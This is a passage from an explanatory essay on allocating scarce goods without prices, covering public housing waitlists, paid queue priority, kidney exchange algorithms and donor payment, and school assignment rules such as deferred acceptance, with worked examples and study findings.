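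|---|---|---|
| Average income of new tenants | $18,252 | $16,903 |
| Tenants in their first-choice development | 52% | 8% |

Taking away choice directed homes to poorer people, because some better-off applicants refused what they were offered. But tenants' average income fell by only about 7 per cent, while the value of each home to its tenant fell by more than 30 per cent. Giving priority to low-income applicants also helped poorer people, with little effect on how well homes suited their tenants. In the journal version, *Targeting In-Kind Transfers through Market Design* (2021), Waldinger concludes that only a strong preference for redistribution could justify ending choice.

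A city should therefore give priority to lower-income applicants first, and restrict choice only if that isn't enough. Los Angeles gave applicants no choice and prioritized those with higher incomes. In the Cambridge simulations, that combination was never the best policy, however much weight society gave to helping the poor. A weakness of the estimates is that they assume nobody would earn less, or report earning less, to move up the list.

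The pattern in Cambridge fits the finding above that poorer households are less selective about affordable housing. *Where to Build Affordable Housing?* (Cook, Li and Binder, 2026) examines the consequences of these differences in demand, in a study of flats that private developers build with American tax credits and must let at below-market rents.

In a model of the Chicago area, moving a new building from the least to the most promising quarter of neighbourhoods brought in five times as many white applicants with moderate needs. These applicants crowded out households that would have applied wherever the building was. A fair lottery sent fewer flats to the neediest than developers' own selection did, because it gave every applicant the same chance and many applicants were relatively well off.

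Tokarski's faster list, for people who agree to take any suitable home, could counter this crowding out, because people who want only a flat in a pleasant neighbourhood would have no reason to join. Everyone else could still choose their home, unlike in the Cambridge simulation. Whether the list worked would depend on three details.

The first question is how many homes to give the list for applicants who would live anywhere. If they make up half of all applicants, as in Cambridge, a list with half the homes would be no faster than the ordinary one. To make it faster, the city would have to give it a larger share, so people who want to choose would wait longer.

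The city must also put good homes on the list. If it offers only homes that other applicants have turned down, it will concentrate the poorest families in the least promising neighbourhoods. Cook and colleagues calculate that a home in the top quarter of neighbourhoods, rather than the bottom quarter, raises a child's lifetime earnings by about $102,000.

The city has to define a "suitable" home before people sign up. The definition should cover the size of the home and any medical needs. A wheelchair user, for example, has good reason to refuse a flat up three flights of stairs. A family that refuses a suitable offer should move to the ordinary list rather than lose its claim.

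### Paying to skip the line

Some public services sell a faster place in the queue. In *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues*, Corvalan (2025) shows why this can leave most people worse off, including some who choose to pay, even though the free line stays open.

Suppose a hospital has three appointments and four patients who each want one. Each hour in line lowers a patient's welfare by 1 unit. With a single free queue, the wait grows to four hours, the longest Hana is willing to wait, and the other three patients get the appointments. The hospital then lets anyone skip the line for a fee. The fee matters little to Hana, who is rich, but a great deal to Jo and Kim, who are poor.

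| Patient | Need | Welfare cost of the fee | Net gain with one free queue | Net gain after the fast lane opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ivan | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Jo | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Kim | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Hana pays for one of the appointments, leaving two for the others, so the free line grows to six hours and Kim gives up. Ivan would rather pay a fee of 5 than wait six hours, but he was better off with the original four-hour wait. If the hospital looked only at sales, it would count Ivan as satisfied and miss that he is worse off than before.

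In Corvalan's model, income alone determines whether a person could gain from the fast lane, regardless of how much they need the service. The model leaves out what the hospital could do with the fees. As with the auction of flats, returning the fees to those who lose could change the result.

### When software does the waiting

Like a line, forms, interviews and trips to an office deter people who don't care much about the good. Arnosti and Shi found that making it more burdensome to take part can be close to the best possible way to reach people with the worst alternatives. Tokarski cites a 2019 study by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, which found that paperwork can improve the targeting of American food assistance. But Cook and colleagues point out that such hurdles can backfire if they mainly deter people in the greatest need. A long form may be harder for someone who is ill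 or about to be evicted.

These hurdles indicate need only if applicants bear the burden themselves. Suppose C and D have software that holds a place in an online queue, reducing the burden of each hour's wait from 1 to 0.1. C would now wait up to 60 hours and D up to 20. The line grows to nine hours, A and B give up, and the needs served fall from 16 to 8. If the software costs money, it works like a paid fast lane that the city never approved. If everyone has it and waiting is no burden at all, the queue no longer indicates need.

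New York's housing lottery offers indirect evidence of what could happen if AI agents made applying almost effortless. The city launched an online portal for the lottery in 2012. *In New York's Affordable Housing Lottery, Fewer Choices Could Make Better Matches* (Kordunsky, 2018) reports that applications had risen 14-fold by 2017, many of them made with a single click. The housing official Vicki Been told the city council that many users ticked "apply to everything", including homes for older people that they were too young for. AI agents could apply just as indiscriminately to programmes that still require long forms, leaving staff with even more files to check.

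Making the forms longer would mostly burden people without such software. A limit on entries is harder to get around, because applicants must still choose which lotteries to give up, even if software fills in the forms. Arnosti and Shi suggest a cap of perhaps five lotteries a year, and applicants for Tokyo's public housing can choose only one district's lottery in each round.

A software agent can fill in forms and stand in a queue for an applicant, but it can't live in the wrong neighbourhood for someone who agreed to accept any suitable home, or go another year without a home in their place. This weakens the case for replacing delays with forms and queues, because software makes those easy to get through while applicants still have to live through a delay themselves.

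A cap on entries needs protection against evasion. Tokarski warns that people who lose a lottery may enter again through relatives or other proxies, and software would make those extra entries easy. The administrator should therefore verify each household once, when it registers, and count every later entry against that household's limit.

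## How does kidney exchange work without a price?

Unlike housing applicants, many kidney patients have something to trade, because a relative or friend has offered them a kidney that doesn't suit them. Around 40 per cent of living donors are incompatible with their intended patient, according to Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025) in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*. The patient can't sell that kidney and buy a suitable one, because almost every country bans payment (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019, *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*). American law also forbids paying donors but expressly allows *kidney exchange*, in which patients trade donors.

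Blood type can prevent a patient from taking a donor's kidney. Type A blood carries the A antigen, type B carries the B antigen, AB carries both and O carries neither. A patient's body attacks a kidney that has an antigen the patient lacks. An O kidney can therefore go to someone of any blood type, but an O patient can take only an O kidney. Some patients also have antibodies against a donor's tissue type, and doctors call those who would reject most donors' kidneys *highly sensitised*.

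The simplest exchange is a swap. Pia has type A blood and her husband has type B, while Raj has type B and his sister has type A. Pia's husband gives a kidney to Raj, and Raj's sister gives one to Pia.

Three pairs can sometimes do what two can't:

| Patient | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Why the donor can't give directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sara | O | A | Blood type |
| Tom | A | B | Blood type |
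| Uma | B | O | Uma has antibodies against the donor's tissue |

Sara's donor gives to Tom, Tom's donor gives to Uma, and Uma's donor gives to Sara. Tom and Uma could have swapped without her, but then the only O kidney would have gone to Tom, and Sara would have received no kidney.

### Top trading cycles

Patients may care which compatible kidney they get, because one from a younger donor, for example, may last longer. An algorithm called *top trading cycles* handles such preferences. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published it in 1974, crediting David Gale, for people trading houses. Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver adapted it to kidneys in 2004. In its basic form it works like this:

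1. Each patient ranks the donors they would accept. Keeping their own donor, which here means continuing to wait, comes last.
2. Each patient points to their favourite donor among those still in the pool.
3. Anyone who follows the pointing from patient to patient must eventually come back to someone they have already passed, which reveals a circle. Everyone in the circle gets the donor they pointed to and leaves with them.
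4. The remaining patients point again, until nobody is left.

Suppose Lena most wants Musa's donor and Musa most wants Lena's. Nina wants Musa's donor first and Petr's second, while Petr wants Lena's first and Nina's second. In the first round, Lena and Musa form a circle, swap donors and leave. In the second, Nina and Petr point to each other and swap.

Nina can't get a better donor by lying about her preferences. Lena and Musa point to each other however Nina ranks the donors, so they leave together, and Nina then gets her favorite of the remaining donors. The same holds for every patient, because any donor they would have preferred left earlier, in a circle of patients who each got their favorite donor still available. The patient can't break that circle by changing their ranking, so the algorithm is strategy-proof. It is also Pareto-efficient, and no group of patients could all do better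 by leaving and trading among themselves.

### What surgery changes

The algorithm puts no limit on the length of a cycle, but hospitals have to. A donor whose patient already has a new kidney might back out, and in most countries no contract can force anyone to give an organ. Hospitals therefore perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Each transplant takes two operations, so a cycle of ten pairs would need twenty at once.

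Long cycles are also more likely to fail, because one illness or bad result in a late blood test can cancel every transplant in them. If each transplant has a 90 per cent chance of going ahead, a three-pair cycle has a 73 per cent chance and a ten-pair cycle only 35 per cent. Most programmes limit cycles to three pairs.

Top trading cycles loses its guarantees under this limit. If only two-pair swaps are possible, every arrangement may leave two pairs who would both rather swap with each other. Most programmes therefore record which transplants are possible, give each one a value, and search for the best set instead of running top trading cycles.

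A *chain* avoids the limit on length. It begins with a donor who has no particular patient in mind and gives to a stranger. That stranger's donor gives to the next patient, and so on, until the last donor gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list. Every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If a donor backs out, the next patient doesn't get the expected kidney but still has a donor to trade, so surgeons can spread the operations over months.

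The first chain of this kind began in 2007 and reached ten transplants in eight months. According to Roth (2026), in *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary*, Matt Jones started it and Ron Bunnell was the first "bridge donor", someone who gives later to keep a chain going. *The New York Times* described a chain of 30 in 2012, but Agarwal and colleagues found that chains in the National Kidney Registry, the largest American programme, typically had four or five transplants. Chains accounted for about 90 per cent of the registry's transplants.

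### Choosing the best set of exchanges

A programme first lists every feasible cycle and chain. It then decides which to carry out by solving this problem:

maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the programme chooses that exchange and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the total weight of the transplants in the exchange, which equals the number of transplants if they all count equally. The constraint limits each pair, and each donor who starts a chain, to one chosen exchange.

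Suppose four pairs allow three exchanges: a swap between pairs 1 and 2, a swap between pairs 3 and 4, and a cycle of pairs 2, 3 and 4. Let a, b and c equal 1 if the corresponding exchange goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The programme maximises the number of transplants, 2a + 2b + 3c. Pair 2 can't be in both the first swap and the cycle, so a + c can't exceed 1. Pairs 3 and 4 can't be in both the second swap and the cycle, so b + c can't exceed 1 either. A coordinator who started with the biggest exchange would choose the cycle and get three transplants, leaving pair 1 with nobody to trade with. Choosing the two swaps gives four transplants, the most possible.

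When only two-pair swaps are allowed, computers can quickly find the best set of swaps even in large pools. Once three-pair cycles are also allowed, no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the pool grows, although Barkel and colleagues describe software that has solved some cases with 1,000 pairs.

The number of transplants is rarely the only goal. Spain's programme first finds the sets of exchanges that produce the most transplants. Among these, it chooses the sets with the most separate exchanges, which keeps each exchange short. It then prefers sets with more built-in fallbacks, such as a three-pair cycle in which two of the pairs could still swap if the third dropped out. It compares the weights of individual transplants last.

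### How many transplants exchange produces

American hospitals carried out 6,419 living-donor kidney transplants in 2024, and 23.4 per cent, about 1,500, came through exchanges, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. The National Kidney Registry reports a higher figure for that year, 1,744, because it also counts some direct donations and kidneys for patients whose donors gave in advance. *Innovative strategies in kidney paired donation* describes one hospital that performed 135 exchange transplants in 2024, 29 of them for patients who already had a compatible donor. Such pairs can join to get a better match, and they make more trades possible for everyone else.

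Britain's programme is smaller. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) lists 164 adult transplants from paired exchange in the year to March 2025, out of 874 from living donors. In the same year, 25 donors who started chains made 66 transplants possible, while each of the 36 who gave directly to the waiting list helped one patient.

Between April 2021 and March 2025, 29 per cent of the transplants that the British programme identified didn't go ahead. Even so, about half of the patients who registered got a transplant through the programme.

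Bigger pools help because a pair needs another pair with the opposite problem, and a single hospital may not have one. Barkel and colleagues review simulations of a joint programme for Britain, Spain and the Netherlands, in which transplants rose as the countries cooperated more closely. But a large pool only works if hospitals enter their patients in it.

### Hospitals that keep their easy matches

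Agarwal and colleagues found that 62 per cent of American exchange transplants from 2008 to 2014 took place within one hospital, outside the three big national programmes. Suppose a hospital has two patients like Uma, each with an O donor whose tissue doesn't suit them. If the hospital can swap the two donors itself, both patients get kidneys. If it sends both pairs to a national programme, each has about an 80 per cent chance of a match, which gives an average of only 1.6 transplants, so a hospital that puts its own patients first will do the swap itself.

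That decision hurts patients elsewhere. The national programme could have matched each O donor with a patient like Sara, whose own donor could then have given to one of the hospital's patients. In a simple model, the two pairs would have led to four transplants instead of two. Agarwal and colleagues estimate just under three with more realistic assumptions.

The records fit this account. Hospitals working alone gave 22.8 per cent of their O donors' kidneys to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5 per cent at the National Kidney Registry. About half of the registry's cases, but almost none of the hospitals', helped highly sensitised patients, who might have had no other match.

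The registry also charged hospitals about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals had to pay for extra tests and paperwork. These costs are tiny compared with the value of a transplant, which Agarwal and colleagues estimate at over $1 million, but most of that value goes to patients and insurers.

"Market Failure in Kidney Exchange" estimated that fixing these problems would add 240 to 500 transplants a year to the total, which was then about 800. That total has since nearly doubled, and the registry has begun rewarding hospitals for easy-to-match pairs, so the number of transplants lost today could be quite different.

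One of their remedies is a points system, in which a hospital would earn points according to how many extra transplants each pair makes possible and use them to get transplants for its own patients. In the simple model, a pair like Uma's earns two points and a pair like Sara's earns none. The programme can honour the points without money by choosing which of many hard-to-match patients to include. The points work rather like the food banks' artificial currency, except that hospitals earn them by contributing.

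The other remedies are to reimburse hospitals for the costs of taking part, or to require them to use a national programme. A requirement could bring most of the gains without creating a monopoly, since the estimates suggest the United States has enough patients for two or three large programmes.

No rule removes the conflict. Top trading cycles prevents a patient from gaining by lying about preferences, but a hospital controls many pairs and can choose which ones to reveal. Itai Ashlagi and Roth proved that a programme can't guarantee more than half of the possible transplants if it promises every hospital at least as many as it could arrange alone and gives no hospital a reason to hide pairs. However, the proof concerns worst cases in a single round, and a points system can do better because hospitals deal with the programme year after year.

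### Should donors be paid?

Exchange mainly helps patients who already have a willing donor. Lentine and colleagues report that 49,249 adults joined the US kidney waiting list in 2024, and 3,743 left it because they died. Supporters of paying donors argue that payment could bring in far more of them. Gary Becker and Julio Elías argued in 2007 that it could eliminate the American waiting list.

Iran has the best-known legal system of payment for kidneys, dating from 1988. A patients' association introduces donors to recipients, the government pays the donor a fixed sum, and the recipient usually adds an agreed amount. Ahad Ghods and Shekoufeh Savaj wrote in 2006 that the system had eliminated the country's waiting list by 1999. Critics say that many Iranians with kidney failure never reached the list because no doctor had diagnosed or referred them. Most sellers are poor, and most of the 300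 Javaad Zargooshi surveyed for a study published in 2001 said they wouldn't do it again.

Much of the American public might accept some ways of paying kidney donors, but not Iran's. Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys*, surveyed 2,666 US residents. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many transplants it would add, but about 18 per cent would switch to supporting it if the increase were large enough. Respondents particularly disliked having patients pay donors directly, which they considered unfair.

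A public agency could avoid that unfairness by paying every donor the same amount and allocating the kidneys by medical priority, so that rich patients would have no advantage over poor ones. But poor people need the money most, so they would probably still supply more than their share of the kidneys. That revives the dispute over whether a ban on sales protects poor people or only takes away one of their options. Opponents also fear that payment would discourage people from donating out of kindness.

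An article from the Cato Institute argues for government-run trials of paying donors, which could show whether payment increases the supply of kidneys and how donors fare afterwards. Good results might persuade the 18 per cent, but not those who object to payment whatever it achieves.

### Whose transplant counts for more

A kidney exchange programme doesn't have to put a price on kidneys, but it still has to decide how much each transplant counts in its formula. Suppose it can arrange either a cycle of three easily matched patients or a swap between two patients, one of them highly sensitised, but not both, because they need the same patient-donor pair. If every transplant counts equally, the programme chooses the cycle, which provides three transplants instead of two. It chooses the swap only if the highly sensitised patient counts more than twice as much as each of the others. No algorithm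 can determine whether that weighting is right, though researchers have tried to learn such weights from the public.

Antibodies and blood type help identify the patients least likely to get a transplant through kidney exchange. In Britain, 57 per cent of registered patients with few or no antibodies got a transplant through the exchange programme between 2021 and 2025, but only three of the 96 who would react to virtually every donor did. The programme found kidneys for 72 per cent of A patients who came with an O donor and for 31 per cent of O patients who came with an A donor. Part of these gaps would remain under any matching formula, because changing the weights can't create compatible donors.

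A points system for hospitals could widen the gap for patients like Sara. Her pair earns no points, so her chances would depend partly on whether her hospital had earned some through other patients. That may be worth accepting if the system produces enough extra transplants.

Barkel and colleagues describe a study for the Dutch programme, which found that maximising years of life in good health, instead of the number of transplants, would result in at most one fewer transplant a year and add a significant number of healthy years. Allocating kidneys from deceased donors involves the same choice between helping more people and gaining more years.

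Even a programme that counts every transplant equally can favour some patients by accident. Several sets of exchanges often tie for the most transplants, and Demeulemeester and colleagues showed in 2025 that standard software doesn't return each of them equally often. An administrator could list the tied sets and pick one at random, but patients who appear in more of the sets would still have better odds. To even out those odds, the administrator would have to give some sets a higher chance than others.

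## How should school places be assigned?

Public schools, like kidney exchanges, have to allocate scarce places without using prices. In many cities, each family ranks the schools it would accept, and each school has a *priority* order that decides whom it takes first if too many apply. School districts, the local bodies that run public schools in America, usually base priorities on criteria such as having a sibling at the school, distance from home or exam results. Random numbers break ties. An algorithm then uses the rankings and priorities to assign places.

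### Two rules, one case

Suppose three students apply to three schools with one seat each. School C takes whoever is left.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1's ranking | A | B | C |
| Student 2's ranking | A | B | C |
| Student 3's ranking | B | A | C |
| School A's priority order | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| School B's priority order | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The *immediate acceptance* rule, also known as the Boston rule, makes every acceptance final:

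1. Each school considers only the students who ranked it first. A takes student 1 and rejects student 2. B takes student 3.
2. Student 2 now asks for B, but B is full, even though student 2 has higher priority there than student 3.
3. Student 2 gets C.

Student 2 lost a place at B by ranking the schools honestly. If student 2 had ranked B first, B would have compared students 2 and 3 in the first round and admitted student 2.

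*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, lets a school change its mind until the end:

1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A holds student 1 and rejects student 2, while B holds student 3.
2. Student 2 applies to B, which prefers student 2 and rejects student 3.
3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1.
4. Student 3 applies to C, which has room. Nobody is left to reject, so the places become final.

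Student 2 gets B by ranking the schools truthfully. B considers a second-round application just as it would a first-round one, so student 2 loses nothing by trying for A first. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students as long as they can list every school they want. If each family could name only one school, student 2 would again have to choose between naming A, at the risk of getting neither school, and settling for B.

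### Justified envy

Under the Boston rule, student 2 has *justified envy*, which means that she wants a seat held by someone with lower priority at that school. Under deferred acceptance, student 3 still envies student 2's seat at B, but this envy is not justified because student 2 has higher priority there.

If families report truthfully, deferred acceptance never creates justified envy, and every student does at least as well as in any other assignment that avoids it. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) adds that no other strategy-proof rule avoids both justified envy and wasted seats.

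The cost is that students can miss out on swaps that would help them. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, give a case like this one:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1's ranking | B | A | C |
| Student 2's ranking | A | B | C |
| Student 3's ranking | A | B | C |
| School A's priority order | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| School B's priority order | 2 | 1 | 3 |

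Student 3 first displaces student 2 at A. Student 2 then displaces student 1 at B, and student 1 displaces student 3 at A. B also rejects student 3, so student 1 ends up at A, student 2 at B and student 3 at C. Students 1 and 2 each hold the other's first choice and would both prefer to swap, which would leave student 3 at C. But student 3 has higher priority at A than student 2, so the swap would give student 3 justified envy. Top trading cycles, the algorithm from the last section, would still make the swap.

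Whether a district should allow it depends on what the priority is for. If student 3 earned the priority in an exam, giving the seat to someone with a lower mark looks like cheating. If the priority came from a random number, it is harder to see what student 3 has lost. In Boston a task force recommended top trading cycles, but officials preferred deferred acceptance. They gave siblings priority so that they could attend the same school, and did not want families to trade that priority for a place elsewhere.

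### Boston and the cost of playing badly

Boston used the immediate acceptance rule until 2005, and its school guide advised parents to "consider choosing less popular schools" for a better chance of their first choice. One group of parents held meetings about ranking strategy. The Lyndon, a popular elementary school, had 50 places. In one year 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second, because a school that fills up in the first round has no places left for families who ranked it second.

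Many families did not know this. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) examined the choices of 15,135 students in 2001–02. They found that 19 per cent had ranked oversubscribed schools both first and second, which wasted the second choice. Of these students, 27 per cent were left unassigned, compared with between 5 and 8 per cent of all applicants in the main entry years. Only 63 of the 782 unassigned students would have got a school on their list by deleting the wasted choice, but this figure covers the harm from just one kind of mistake.

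The city reported that between 77 and 86 per cent of students got the school they had ranked first, but this overstated how many got their favourite, because some families were afraid to rank it first and instead put a school they were more likely to get.

Boston switched to deferred acceptance in 2005. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all. England banned the Boston rule and its variants in 2007. Chicago dropped a version of it in 2009, after officials saw that high-scoring students were losing places purely because of the order they had listed schools in. Families had already applied, so the city asked them all to rank the schools again.

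### New York and the slow exchange of letters

New York's main problem was that its process was too slow. Students could apply to five of more than 500 high-school programmes, and each programme sent its own offers by post. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth report in *The New York City High School Match* that about 50,000 students initially got offers, and 17,000 of them got more than one. Other students had to wait for seats until those 17,000 had chosen. After three rounds of letters, about 30,000 students went to schools they had never listed.

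For students entering in 2004, the city let families rank 12 programmes, ran deferred acceptance on a computer and made most students a single offer. The number of students who got none of their chosen schools fell to about 3,000.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017) later compared the two years in more detail in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*. Their count of students placed by officials is higher for the new system, partly because it covers a final round that also dealt with appeals.

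| New York high schools | Old system, 2002–03 | Deferred acceptance, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Students placed by officials in the final round | 26,098 of 70,358 (37%) | 7,143 of 66,921 (11%) |
| Students who then left the city's public schools | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Average distance to assigned school | 3.36 miles | 4.05 miles |

The longer lists helped, but the faster processing helped more. In simulations, about a quarter of applicants got no place when they could list five choices and the number of rounds was unlimited, compared with about half when they could list 12 choices but there were only three rounds.

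Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also estimated how much students valued each school. On a scale where 0 meant sending everyone to the nearest school with room and 100 meant the best possible assignment, the new system scored 80. Random tie-breaking causes some avoidable losses, but moving to the best assignment without justified envy would have added only 0.6 points. Making every helpful swap, even those that created justified envy, would have added another 2.7. Test scores and graduation rates also rose among the kinds of students whom officials had most often placed by hand.

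A city where schools still send out their own offers therefore has far more to gain from putting the schools into one system than from perfecting the algorithm. However, the scale takes the existing schools as given, so a score of 80 does not mean most students got a good school.

### Why families still misreport

Families gain nothing by misstating their preferences under a strategy-proof rule, but many still do. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents in and around Colchester, England, and put them in groups of 18 competing for places at seven imaginary schools. Each parent had a set list of preferences and earned £55 for a place at the top school, falling to £2 for the bottom one.

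Some parents faced deferred acceptance, and others faced one of two rules that are not strategy-proof. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* removes some of the losses in the swap example by setting aside priorities that don't help the student who holds them. The *rank-minimising* rule ignores priorities and minimises the average rank of the assigned schools, where an average of 1 means everyone got their first choice.

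| Rule | Parents who reported truthfully | Average rank if everyone had been truthful | Average rank in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 26% | 2.72 | 2.84 |
| Efficiency-adjusted | 29% | 2.44 | 2.74 |
| Rank-minimising | 23% | 1.66 | 2.35 |

Misreporting eliminated more than half of the rank-minimising rule's expected advantage over deferred acceptance, and nearly two-thirds of the efficiency-adjusted rule's. The alternatives also left more students with justified envy, 29 per cent under the efficiency-adjusted rule and half under the rank-minimising rule. Parents still misreported under deferred acceptance, but doing so never helped anyone and rarely changed where they ended up.

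The results may depend on how much practice people get, and most parents choose a school only once or twice. In an earlier experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, students played 20 rounds. They were truthful 67 per cent of the time under the efficiency-adjusted rule and 44 per cent under deferred acceptance, and the efficiency-adjusted rule produced much more efficient results.

Confusion is not the only cause, since 88 per cent of participants in the Colchester experiment passed a quiz on the rules. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) suggests that some students deliberately leave out a school they would love because they expect a rejection and want to avoid the disappointment. This would fit a finding reported in *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) that applicants to Chilean universities tend to omit programmes that will probably reject them, even when they have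 space left on their lists.

Many applicants in Chile's school system make the opposite mistake, overestimating their chances and stopping their search too early. Trials in Chile and New Haven, Connecticut, gave families a live estimate of their risk of getting no place, based on the applications received so far. Che and colleagues report that these warnings significantly reduced the number of students left without a place. An AI administrator would already have the data to offer such warnings. It should also let families list as many schools as they like, because a short list makes it risky to name a popular school. New York's limit of 12 schools affected more than 22,000 students in the first year.

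### The case for letting families gamble

Rankings don't show how strongly a family prefers one school to another. The Boston rule reveals a little of this, because naming a popular school first is risky and families will do it only if they badly want a place there.

Suppose Eve, Finn and Gita, who earlier used tokens to buy chances of getting flats, now want places at three schools. They value the schools as they valued the flats, at 10, 2 and 0 for Eve and Finn, and 10, 8 and 0 for Gita. Nobody has priority. Deferred acceptance uses their rankings but not how much they value each school. All three rankings are the same, so it does no better than the plain lottery, which was worth 4 each to Eve and Finn and 6 to Gita.

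Under the Boston rule, Gita can rank the middle school first and be sure of getting it, which is worth 8 to her. Eve and Finn then each have an even chance of getting the best school, which gives each of them an expected value of 5. All three gain, as they did with the tokens. But if Finn wrongly believes he has no chance at the best school and also ranks the middle one first, his expected value falls to 1, below the 4 he would have had under deferred acceptance.

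Mistakes like Finn's are common. In New Haven, families' estimates of their chances were off by 37 percentage points on average. Studies that assume families know the odds usually find that the Boston rule produces more welfare than deferred acceptance. Studies in New Haven and Amsterdam that accounted for families' actual mistakes found the opposite.

The Boston rule also favours families who can afford a private school if they miss out on the public school they want. In Barcelona, where only 4 per cent of schools are private, 14 per cent of the families who took a risk and missed their preferred public school moved to a private one.

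However, dropping the rule doesn't always help poorer children. Che and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Terrier and colleagues, which found that these children ended up in worse schools on average after England banned the rule. In areas with selective schools, some richer families had been too cautious to name the most popular ones, even where their children would have got in. The ban made it safe to name them, so competition for those schools increased and poorer children lost an accidental advantage.

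By 2024, 50 countries used the Boston rule for primary schools in at least some areas, and 17 used deferred acceptance. Seattle adopted deferred acceptance in 1999 but explained the change so poorly that few people knew about it until 2008, and within a few years it had gone back to the Boston rule.

### What an algorithm can't supply

San Francisco's school district voted to abandon its assignment algorithm and design a new system because the old one was not making education more equal in practice. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) trace such failures to the assumptions behind the algorithms. Designers assume that families already have settled preferences over all the schools and will report them truthfully.

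Evidence from New York supports the criticism. Of the families there who applied again after their first assignment, more than 70 per cent reversed their original ranking, mostly because they had learned more about the schools. Black and Hispanic families were also less likely to know that some of the better schools existed. Even an algorithm that gives a family the first choice on its list can therefore assign it a different school from the one it would have chosen with better information.

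In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) object to making the satisfaction of individual preferences the goal of school assignment. They argue that this goal can hold back social justice when good places are scarce, and that families need ways to take part in decisions beyond ranking schools. A parent with no good school within reach can only rank the bad ones, because the form provides no way to ask for a better one.

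Better information can't create more places either. In a simulation of New York, when every family chose by academic quality and travel time, minority students got offers from worse schools because more families competed for the best ones. Even Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, who designed New York's new system, wrote in their conclusions that "New York City needs more good schools."

School choice may sometimes help to create good schools. In 2012 Los Angeles gave families in about a third of the district a choice among several local schools, while the rest of the district kept neighbourhood assignment. Campos and Kearns found large gains in achievement and college enrolment, partly because the weaker schools improved once they had to compete for students. The gains came from giving families a choice of schools, not from a better method of processing their lists of preferred schools. Other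 cities may not see the same results.

### The algorithm and the priorities are separate choices

In the first example, student 3 ended up at C, the school nobody wanted, because of the priorities rather than deferred acceptance itself. The next table shows this by changing the priorities while keeping the algorithm and the students' rankings the same.

| School A's priority order | School B's priority order | Gets A | Gets B | Gets C |
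|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | Student 1 | Student 3 | Student 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 1 |

Any of the three can end up at C, and none of these results involves justified envy, because the priorities define which envy is justified. If a district gives priority to children who live near a good school and only rich families can afford homes there, deferred acceptance will give the places to rich children, and a poor child who loses out will have no justified envy.

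School systems commonly give priority based on address. Idoux estimated that admission criteria, mainly those based on distance, account for about half of the racial segregation among New York's public middle schools. Two local reforms that reduced academic selection made school offers three times less segregated, although more white and high-income families then left the public system.

Families can also respond by moving. Park and Hahm estimated that replacing priorities with a lottery at high-performing Manhattan schools would reduce racial gaps in assignments by 7 per cent, but by only half as much once families had moved. Travel also remains a burden under any priority order. In Boston's pre-kindergarten programme, racial gaps in the quality of assigned schools were no smaller than they would have been under neighbourhood assignment, apparently because the better schools were too far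 away for many Black families.

The choice of algorithm deserves some care, because it determines whether families can rank schools honestly without hurting their chances and whether thousands of students are left unmatched. But it can be made largely on technical grounds. Whether a sibling at the school, a short walk or a poor neighbourhood should count for more is a moral choice, like setting the weights in a points list, and should be made by people who answer to the public.

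A priority may not have the effect a school board intends. Boston meant to favour neighbours for half of each school's seats, but Sönmez explains that this preference in effect disappeared between 2005 and 2013. The software filled the neighbours' half first, which gave those seats to the neighbours with the best random numbers. The remaining neighbours had worse numbers, so they did badly in the open half. Before a school board votes on a priority, the administrator should run the previous year's applications with and without it and report which children would change schools.

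## What happens when a score decides who needs a good most?

School districts rank children by a few simple facts, such as whether a sibling already attends the school. Hospitals and housing offices often combine many more facts into one priority score. Whoever designs the score has to decide what counts as need, which can mean being worst off now, gaining most from the good or having waited longest. These definitions can lead to different choices between two hypothetical patients who want the same kidney.

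| | Ruth, 66 | Sam, 38 | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 4 | 11 | Ruth, if need means being worst off |
| Extra years from a transplant | 5 | 14 | Sam, if need means gaining most |
| Years on dialysis | 2 | 5 | Sam, if need means having waited longest |

Dialysis filters the blood by machine when the kidneys fail. If Ruth had started it six years ago, waiting time would favour her instead. Waiting time counts partly for fairness, as in any queue, and partly as a sign of harm, because patients' health tends to decline the longer they spend on dialysis.

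### How the American kidney list works

About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor, according to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026). When a donor dies, software lists the compatible patients in order of priority. An organ procurement organisation, the local body that recovers the organs, then offers each kidney to patients in that order, and each patient's hospital accepts or refuses it.

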